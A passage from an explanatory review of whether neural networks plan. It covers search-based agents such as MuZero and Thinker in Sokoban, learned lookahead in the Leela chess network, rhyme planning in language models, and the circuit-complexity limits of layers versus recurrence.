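ATreeC arranges its layers as a tree containing every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. Guez and colleagues tested it with a depth of two or three, which is short for Sokoban, where solutions typically take about 30 moves. They also gave the network no extra training signal to make its internal steps correspond to real moves, so its layers formed a search tree but did not necessarily model the game. This may be why it solved only 57% of levels.

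MCTSnets follow Monte Carlo tree search more closely. That algorithm grows a tree by repeatedly simulating promising continuations and passing the results back towards the root. MCTSnets take the same steps in the same order, but use learned networks instead of hand-written rules to choose, evaluate and combine simulations. They solved 84% of Sokoban levels, but they learned by imitating an expert, so that figure isn't directly comparable with those of agents trained on reward.

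### Search over a learned model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MuZero as the successor of AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with tree search but relied on a perfect simulator of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three learned functions:

```
s⁰      = h(past observations)
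rᵏ , sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹ , aᵏ)
pᵏ , vᵏ = f(sᵏ)
```

The function h turns what the agent has seen into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and predicts which actions look promising (p) and how much reward is still to come (v).

Each simulation starts at the root s⁰ and descends the tree, favouring actions that have a high average return so far, a high p or few previous visits. When it reaches an action not yet tried in that position, it applies g once, adds the new state to the tree and evaluates it with f. It then updates the average return of every action on the path, using the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted v at the end. After all the simulations, the agent chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each first action.

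In the small Sokoban position from the first section, some simulations would push box 1 up into the corner. The predicted reward for that push is high, but a well-trained f would give the resulting state a low value because the level can no longer be solved. The push's average return would fall, and the procedure would use its remaining simulations on other moves, which makes it search in the full sense used here.

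Training makes the predicted rewards match the real ones, v match the returns that followed, and p match the move probabilities that the search produced. Nothing forces the hidden state to resemble a board. This model differs considerably from I2A's image predictor, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, with uses ranging from predictive dynamics to video generation. MuZero's dynamics function is also recurrent, since it feeds each hidden state back in to compute the next.

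MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the thinking time used in training. On Atari games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent already played well when it chose moves using only its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training.

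When trained on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with a standard model-free method and no search, a version of MuZero learned more slowly than the original and reached a much lower final score. This result supports built-in search as much for producing better training targets as for choosing moves.

### Learning how to use a model

Chung and colleagues' Thinker agent has a learned model but no hand-written search. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each step, it picks an action to try in the model and decides whether to return to the present position afterwards. The system forces a return after five steps. Imagined steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to use the model only to the extent that doing so improves its real moves. Agents learned to abandon a rollout when it reached a position they could not undo, which ordinary Monte Carlo tree search does not do.

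To make learning easier, the system gives the agent a running summary of its rollouts, which lists the mean and best return found after each action and the number of times the agent has tried that action. When Chung and colleagues removed this summary, the agent learned more slowly and ended slightly worse. When they kept the summary but removed the agent's recurrent memory, performance hardly changed. When they removed both, the agent failed to learn to plan because it could not recall its earlier rollouts. So even an agent with a model needed recurrence or a hand-made substitute for the information it would have carried.

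Chung and colleagues compared Thinker with other agents on the unfiltered Sokoban levels, using some results from earlier papers. One of those agents, Dreamer-v3, learns a model and trains its policy on simulated play.

| Agent | Built-in planning parts | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | learned model | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | none | 80% | 93% |
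| DRC, retrained | none | 68% | 92% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 45% |
| I2A | learned model, fixed rollouts | 21% | 43% |
| Dreamer-v3 | learned model | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | learned model, tree search | 0% | 21% |
| VIN | layers imitate value iteration | 12% | 21% |
| ATreeC | layers form a search tree | 1% | 3% |

Agents with a model appear both at the top and near the bottom of this ranking, so having a model does not explain it. Thinker outperformed the DRC but took about seven days to train on the same workstation, compared with two for the DRC. MuZero took ten days with 100 simulations per move.

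Bush and colleagues write that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban. That is true after 50 million steps, but MuZero does far better with longer training and a suitable network. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports a MuZero agent that solved 97% of levels. The agent used a DRC(3,1) as its dynamics function, so the strongest MuZero result in Sokoban comes from tree search over a model built from the same kind of layers whose sufficiency is in dispute.

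### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to compute the targets that train its policy, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves during testing. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks. In place of search, they used one step of lookahead to compute the training targets and took moves directly from the learned policy. The scores below run from 0 for an untrained agent to 100 for full MuZero.

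| Where the agent used deep search | Sokoban | 9×9 Go | Median of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.5 |
| Moves during training | 0.0 | 34.5 | 66.7 |
| Training targets and moves during training | 88.1 | 55.5 | 90.3 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search in Sokoban came during training. An agent trained with search still solved 85% of levels when it took its test moves directly from the policy. That policy consists of a feedforward encoder and a few output layers, because the recurrent dynamics function runs only during search. Search at test time still mattered in Sokoban, since the share of unsolved levels rose from 3% to 15% without it, although Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Go and Acrobot, a task of balancing a double pendulum, benefited strongly. In Go, removing search at test time reduced the agent's win rate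 against a strong amateur program from 72% to 40%.

The policies for Sokoban and Go performed reasonably well even with search trees limited to two steps during training, though deeper trees gave better results in both. Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, require less sophisticated reasoning than they appear to. If Sokoban is one of them, success in it is weaker evidence that the DRC plans.

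Even with a good model and a systematic search, an agent can also plan badly. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the true game simulator but replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the learned policy and examines every action at one depth before going deeper, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, an agent that looked one step ahead in the real game and chose the move with the highest estimated value did substantially worse than the policy alone. The value estimates were probably unreliable for moves the policy rarely made, all of which breadth-first search considers. Chung and colleagues similarly found that Thinker failed to learn without a learned policy and value function to guide its rollouts.

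Having a model also did not lead to strong generalisation. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

Search at decision time shows its clearest advantage on the hardest Sokoban levels, where Guez and colleagues used Levin Tree Search. This algorithm explores positions in increasing order of their depth divided by the probability that a learned policy assigns to the moves leading there. If the policy gives a 30-move solution a probability of one in a thousand, the search needs at most about 30,000 positions to find it. Guided by a DRC(1,1), the search solved 94% of the hard levels, while DRC(9,1) alone solved 80%. The search took about 11 seconds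 per level, compared with less than one second for DRC(9,1).

The comparison favours search in one respect, since the algorithm could try moves in the true game and take them back, while the network could not undo a push. But advocates of explicit search recommend exactly this ability. The result suggests that a recurrent network can plan quickly and well, yet fail on many problems that a slower, systematic procedure would solve. Guez and colleagues did not test the network with twelve times as much computation, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done.

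### Must a capable agent have a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture and training. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

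Their agents receive a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach square A, then reach square B", or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem states that one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

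|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof infers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent slips with an unknown probability when it steps on an icy square. It must choose one of two outcomes to achieve over its next 100 attempts at that step. It takes action a first if it chooses at most k slips, and action b first if it chooses more than k. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so as k rises from 0 to 100, its first action switches from b to a near the expected number of slips. If it switches at about 30, the slip probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for other squares and actions recovers the whole model.

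The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, though for randomised agents the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

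Multi-step goals are essential to this argument. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

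The theorem doesn't apply directly to the DRC in Sokoban. A box in a corner stays there, so the player can't get from every state to every other, and the DRC pursues a single goal instead of accepting new ones. The move-encoding weights that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found are therefore better evidence about the DRC than the theorem is.

For agents that meet the conditions, the theorem is about the information they contain, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the conditions, and one could extract a model from it with the same series of bets, even though the table computes nothing about the future. The result applies equally to recurrent and feedforward networks.

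An agent with sufficiently broad competence learns a model anyway, which weakens the claim that designers must build one in. Richens and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson, arguing that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Because learning a model is unavoidable, they say, architectures such as LeCun's and MuZero may as well learn one explicitly and benefit in data efficiency and planning. In Sokoban, that benefit has depended heavily on the design. After 50 million steps, Thinker was slightly ahead of the DRC, and MuZero was more than 70 points behind it.

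## The case that layers can do the work of recurrence

A recurrent network that runs for k ticks on one observation applies the same function, f, k times. A feedforward network with k copies of f stacked as layers computes the same result. A deep enough network could therefore perform successive steps of planning in successive layers, which would make recurrence unnecessary for lookahead over a bounded horizon. For example, thirty layers that each performed one update of value iteration would be enough for a goal 30 moves away.

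The copy needs k times as many weights, and in this example the procedure would fail on a goal 31 moves away. The copy also starts again from the current board at every move, so it can't continue a plan it began earlier. It takes experiments to find out whether ordinary training produces layers that look ahead at all, and the most detailed experiments are on chess.

### Strong chess without search

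Chess engines such as Stockfish search through many continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a feedforward network could replace. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, divides its input into parts, and in each layer every part can collect information from the others through attention.

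The largest transformer had 16 layers and 270 million weights. On the chess site Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with a 400-simulation search and 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

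However, the program runs the network once for every legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program therefore compares the first moves outside the network, although it looks no further ahead. The 15-layer network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) rates all the legal moves in a single pass. It reached a rating of 2347, against 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Its design is less general because its attention learns a separate relation for each pair of squares, which makes it easy to connect a bishop with its diagonals.

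Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of weights constant. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that depth may allow a transformer to unroll an iterative computation, such as a search, across its layers. The rise from four to eight layers fits this idea, but the drop from two to four does not. The deeper networks were also narrower, so the lack of improvement beyond 16 layers doesn't show that more depth wouldn't help a larger network.

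The network had no memory between moves, which made it harder to finish won games. Its training data valued every forced mate at 100%, regardless of length, so it rated several winning moves about equally. It could begin one winning line, switch to another on the next move and eventually draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that consulted Stockfish in such positions. Better training data might also have helped, but a recurrent network could at least have kept a record of the line it had begun.

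As in Sokoban, strong play alone doesn't establish lookahead.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. Without the engine's tree search, this network chooses a move in one pass and has a Lichess rating above 2600. The version studied, T82-768x15x24h, is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine what it stores at a particular square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that determines how much information every square takes from every other.

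Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They discarded every puzzle that the main network failed and every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules might be enough for those. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, which makes sense only because a pawn has to capture it and White's rook can then give checkmate on h4.

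Their main technique was activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, and chose alterations that strongly affected the main network but hardly affected the weaker one. They then ran the main network on the original board while replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the network less likely to choose the correct move, the activations at that square contained information it was using. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct first move.

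In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55. So in the example, the network's activations at h4 affect whether it moves a knight to g6, although the rook has not yet reached h4. In late layers, the effect shifts to the destination of the first move.

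One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, accounts for part of this shift. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, the one in this head that carries information from the third move's destination to the first's. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square it moves to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

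They also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. For each square y, it computes the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at y and at the first move's destination, and U, V and c are learned. The highest score identified the correct square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% when they trained the same probe on a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles made such high accuracy possible, because each has one best line and the network had already solved it.

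The interventions are strong evidence of lookahead in a feedforward network, at least for these positions. They don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, against 47% of the original ones, and the interventions had weaker effects when it landed elsewhere. The results are not evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

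Both Leela and the networks of Ruoss and colleagues learned from the output of a search algorithm. Leela's network was trained on tree searches guided by an earlier network, as well as on reward. These chess results therefore show that layers can perform lookahead and that training on search output can produce it, but not that model-free training would do the same.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

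*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study of Leela to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the destination square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching that of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than a probe on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit. Probes could also read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect.

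The head L12H12 responds most strongly when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there and the player then moves somewhere else. This pattern can occur at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. Depending on the puzzle, the head carries information from the destination of the third, fifth or seventh move to that of the first. Leela therefore handles several future moves in parallel rather than advancing its lookahead by one move per layer, which helps explain how 15 layers can be enough.

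To study alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about what would follow each. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. L12H12 also carried information back along the two lines separately.

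Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. The experiment is good evidence that it looks ahead along more than one, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the other. The network could therefore score each first move separately, based partly on what follows it, and never compare the two lines before the output. This would still come close to search as defined here if the scores reflected predicted outcomes, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do. The sample is also small, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

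### When later layers override the lookahead

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move from the same network after each layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and had the resulting players compete. The rating was 993 after the sixth layer, 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 after all fifteen, so the last three layers added more than the first twelve. The middle layers' move rankings barely correlated with the final ranking. This looks more like a series of different preferences than the steady improvement of one plan, with captures and checks preferred early and the solution often appearing late.

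In some puzzles the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The third move's destination was still unusually important, cutting the same attention weight in L12H12 still made the correct move less likely, and a probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Lookahead was evidently still working, but the network played a different move. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

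Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety in the late layers. When they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general test set that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

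In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Running the network again on the two resulting positions would therefore usually have exposed the mistake. A single pass does not include this check, but the full engine evaluates later positions during its search, and it recovered forgotten puzzles when it had enough time. Leela's lookahead influences its move probabilities in these puzzles, but not enough to determine the move.

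### A feedforward network in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine blocks of convolutional layers as a baseline for the DRC. Like the DRC, it learned Sokoban from reward alone, not from a search algorithm. They then trained a probe on the activations of all its layers to predict the direction in which each box would next leave each square. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%, a measure that combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. It still predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

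The DRC(3,3) probe scored 86.4%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the ResNet probe had 1,024 inputs per square, against 192 for the DRC, and the researchers tested the two on levels of different difficulty. For probes trained on single layers of the ResNet, the score rose over the early layers to a maximum of 63.9%. The probe trained on all layers together scored higher, which suggests that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The plan didn't improve as the episode went on, as one would expect of a network without memory.

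Taufeeque and colleagues present this as the same kind of plan representation they found in the DRC. But for the ResNet they report probes and no interventions, so they show only the first of their two conditions for a causally represented plan.

Bush and colleagues did intervene on a different ResNet, a 24-block network that they trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. Probes for the direction of box pushes improved until about the tenth layer, and probes for the player's own movements until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues infer that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then how the player must move. In one game level, the plan decoded from earlier layers pushed two boxes to the same target, while the plan decoded from later layers pushed one of them to a target further away. Such revisions would be expected if the network evaluated its plans, but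 Bush and colleagues show how the plan develops in only four levels, and in two of them it was still unsuccessful by layer ten.

When Bush and colleagues edited the activations to suggest a different route on simple test levels, the agent usually followed it. The edits worked best in the first layer, although the probes were less accurate there. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in that layer and then refines it, which would make the early version the easiest to redirect. But if the convolutions are as small as the DRC's, the first layer can combine information only from nearby squares, so it probably holds local suggestions and not yet a plan for the whole board. Bush and colleagues call the results preliminary, but together with the probe results, they make it likely that a feedforward network can learn to plan from reward alone.

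The recurrent network still solves more levels. Figures from Taufeeque and colleagues show how its lead on medium levels changed during training.

| Training steps | ResNet | DRC(3,3) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.6% | 47.9% | 29.3 |
| 500 million | 39.7% | 66.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 50.0% | 70.4% | 20.4 |
| 2 billion | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 |

The gap shrinks with training, but the ResNet after two billion steps still performed worse than the DRC after 500 million. The ResNet is larger and has more convolutions per move, so a lack of size or depth probably doesn't explain the gap. The DRC's carried state is a better explanation, since carrying state helped in the controlled comparison by Anokhin and colleagues. But recurrence doesn't guarantee an advantage, since DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, did worse than the ResNet on medium levels.

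### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token it writes is fed back to it as input, but within a single forward pass a standard transformer is feedforward. Researchers looking for hidden planning therefore ask whether the model represents a later word before writing the words that lead up to it.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning. After a first line ending in "night", a model can choose "light" as the last word of the second line before starting that line, or it can write several words and then pick a rhyme that fits. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents properties of the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, this representation affects the intermediate words so that they lead up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence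 of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and compares their planning circuits with those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Haiku.

Other results suggest that the ability depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyme word, and compared their accuracy at the line break and at the first word of the new line. A clear advantage at the line break suggests the model stores information about the rhyme there in particular. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage rose from 0.11 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had an advantage clearly above zero. Probes alone can't show that the model uses this information to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

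*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as doing latent planning only if an internal representation causes a particular later word and also shapes the text before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, not "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, this ability grew with size. The models that planned had features representing "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and those with 4 to 8 billion weights had the beginnings of such a mechanism.

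Hanna and Ameisen found that models often identified a couplet's rhyme in advance, but that even large ones seldom planned far ahead. This is compatible with the more positive results, since a model can store the sound of a rhyme without using it to plan the whole line. Models also usually represent only a single word or sound in advance. That counts as lookahead if it affects the words before it, but it is much less than the sequence of box pushes that probes can decode in Sokoban.

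Growth with model size is only indirect evidence that layers matter. Larger language models tend to have more layers, but they also have wider layers and more weights, and these experiments don't separate the effects.

### A choice that depends on the end of the path

The best-known case against lookahead in language models is a simple graph puzzle, Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task. The graph has several arms that meet at a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a target at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the target. Suppose the connections are 7–3, 5–2, 7–5 and 3–9, the centre is 7 and the target is 2. The answer is 7, 5, 2. To choose 5 rather than 3 as the first step, the model has to trace the path back from 2. Each later step only requires following one connection from the point just reached.

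*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) recounts Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that models trained to predict the next token guessed at random at the junction unless they wrote out intermediate steps. The same models succeeded when they had to write the path backwards from the target, which never requires a choice. Both transformers and state-space models failed at the original task. State-space models carry a state from token to token, so this form of recurrence did not solve the problem. The result is equally strong evidence against the claims that recurrence is enough and that layers are enough.

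Later researchers did get next-token models to solve the task, and Trainin and colleagues studied what this requires. They compared two kinds of model with the same transformer design. The autoregressive model writes the path from left to right. The diffusion model starts with the whole path hidden and fills in the positions over several passes, in any order. Both could reach comparable accuracy, but the number of training examples the autoregressive model needed grew much faster with the size of the graph. A run counted as successful if the model produced more than 95% of paths without error on ten consecutive tests, within 50 million training examples.

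Trainin and colleagues trained their models to predict the whole text, including the description of the graph. When they trained on the path alone, the models needed many more examples. Learning to predict the description was critical for the autoregressive model, even though the description is part of the question, not the answer.

The diffusion model learned faster because it filled in the path from the target back to the centre, one easy step at a time. Each pass builds on the output of the last, so this is not lookahead within a single pass. When Trainin and colleagues asked both models for only the first step away from the centre, so that neither could write down the rest of the path first, they needed similar numbers of examples.

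The autoregressive model has no such shortcut in the original task. It has to identify the correct arm before it writes the first step, so whenever it succeeds, its layers must have connected the target to the centre in one pass. Its layers could therefore do the lookahead, at least on the graphs it mastered. The difficulty was that the model needed so many examples to learn it through ordinary training.

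## The case that the number of serial steps is what matters

Each layer in a network, like each pass through a loop, builds on the result of the one before. Some researchers think this is all that planning requires of an architecture. In their view, working out a plan takes a certain number of steps that depend on one another, and a network can plan if it completes enough of them before it acts. Those steps may come from a loop, a stack of layers, or reasoning that the network writes down and reads back.

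Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make the strongest general case for this. They argue that progress in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of dynamic systems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They use Sudoku as an example. A group of people could fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so most of the group would have to wait. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

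### Finding the way through a maze

In the maze below, the goal G is only two rows above the player @, but the path to it goes around the right end of a wall and takes 12 moves.

```
##########
###G     #
######## #
#  @     #
##########
```

To choose between left and right, a network can compute how far each square is from the goal. It starts with d₀ = 0 at the goal and a large number, say 99, everywhere else. For all the open squares at once, it then repeats

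dₖ₊₁(x) = min( dₖ(x), 1 + min over neighbours y of dₖ(y) )

while the wall squares stay at 99. This is value iteration for a game in which every move costs one point. Correct distances spread by one square per step. After five steps, the open squares in the top row hold the numbers 0 to 5. After 12 steps, the maze looks like this:

```
 #  #  0  1  2  3  4  5
 #  #  #  #  #  #  #  6
99 99 12 11 10  9  8  7
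```

Until the eleventh step, the squares to the player's left and right both hold 99, so there is no basis for choosing between them. At the eleventh step, the right square changes to 11 while the left still holds 99, so the player should go right. The twelfth step also gives the length of the path.

A single recurrent layer can do this. The rule is the same at every square and uses only the values of that square and its four neighbours, which a three-by-three convolution covers. The minimum of a and b equals a − max(0, a − b), and max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a standard nonlinear function in neural networks. The layer therefore needs only a few ReLU operations in a row at each square. Its hidden state holds the distances, and the observation supplies the walls and the goal.

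A feedforward network with k layers of this kind completes k updates before producing its output. Every square more than k moves from the goal still holds 99, so a player whose neighbouring squares are all that far away gets no guidance. This limit comes from the procedure rather than the maze, since a different network might detect that the left-hand passage is a dead end, which requires checking only a few squares.

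### Loops as stacks of layers

A recurrent network run for T steps is equivalent to a T-layer network with shared weights, so a suitable T-layer network can compute anything the recurrent network can compute in T steps.

The loop has two advantages. Its number of steps is open-ended, because the user can choose T after training. It also reuses its weights, which affects learning. If L is the training error, the correction to a shared weight W is the sum of the corrections to its copies Wₜ in all the layers of the stack:

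∂L/∂W = Σₜ ∂L/∂Wₜ

In the maze, a twelfth layer with its own weights would affect only squares at least 12 moves from the goal, so it could learn its update only from mazes with paths that long. A shared layer learns the same update from every step in every maze.

A network can have fewer serial steps than layer passes. Over 20 moves, DRC(3,3) makes 180 passes through its layers, which form a single chain only because of the top-down connection between ticks. Without it, each layer depends only on its own previous output and on the layer below, so the longest chain has 62 passes. Yet the agent did almost as well without this connection, which suggests that the original agent was not using most of its available serial steps.

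### Universality and its assumptions

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can in principle run any computer program. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that needs only one recurrent layer.

A network can store a stack of symbols in the digits of one number, s. In one such code, the network adds a 1 to the stack by replacing s with s/4 + 3/4, and adds a 0 by replacing it with s/4 + 1/4. Starting from an empty stack, s = 0, adding a 0 and then a 1 gives 1/4 and then 13/16. If s is at least 3/4, the top symbol is a 1, and the network removes it by computing 4s − 3, which in this example restores 1/4. Two stacks can serve as a computer's memory, one for everything to the left of the current position and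 one for everything to the right.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic with as many digits as the computation requires. This code uses two binary digits per symbol, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 symbols. A network with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states, so it can't be universal. The proof also assumes that the network can run for as long as it needs and that somebody has chosen the right weights. It therefore supports the claim that recurrence is sufficient in principle, under these generous assumptions, but has no bearing on whether training would find a planning procedure.

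### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Theorists use Boolean circuits to measure serial steps independently of a network's design. A circuit is made of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. If every gate has its own processor, depth corresponds to computing time. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. They call all other problems inherently serial.

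The class TC⁰ is much more restrictive. Its circuits have the same depth however long the input is, although they may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their number of layers doesn't grow with the input. A layer mostly weights numbers and adds them up, and circuits with majority gates can add a long list of numbers in constant depth. The proof limits how many digits each number may have, and that limit grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

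Such a transformer probably can't, for example, keep track of five balls through a long series of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5, swap 4 and 2". A recurrent network can store the current arrangement, one of 120, and update it after each swap. No TC⁰ circuit can solve the problem for every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it and whose circuits have logarithmic depth. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found in experiments that a simple recurrent network with one layer learned the task, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

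Even so, tracking swaps doesn't require many serial steps. A network can merge neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If training found this method and each layer did one round, a transformer of ordinary depth would have enough layers for very long series of swaps.

### Why linear recurrence falls short

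State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, update their state linearly:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

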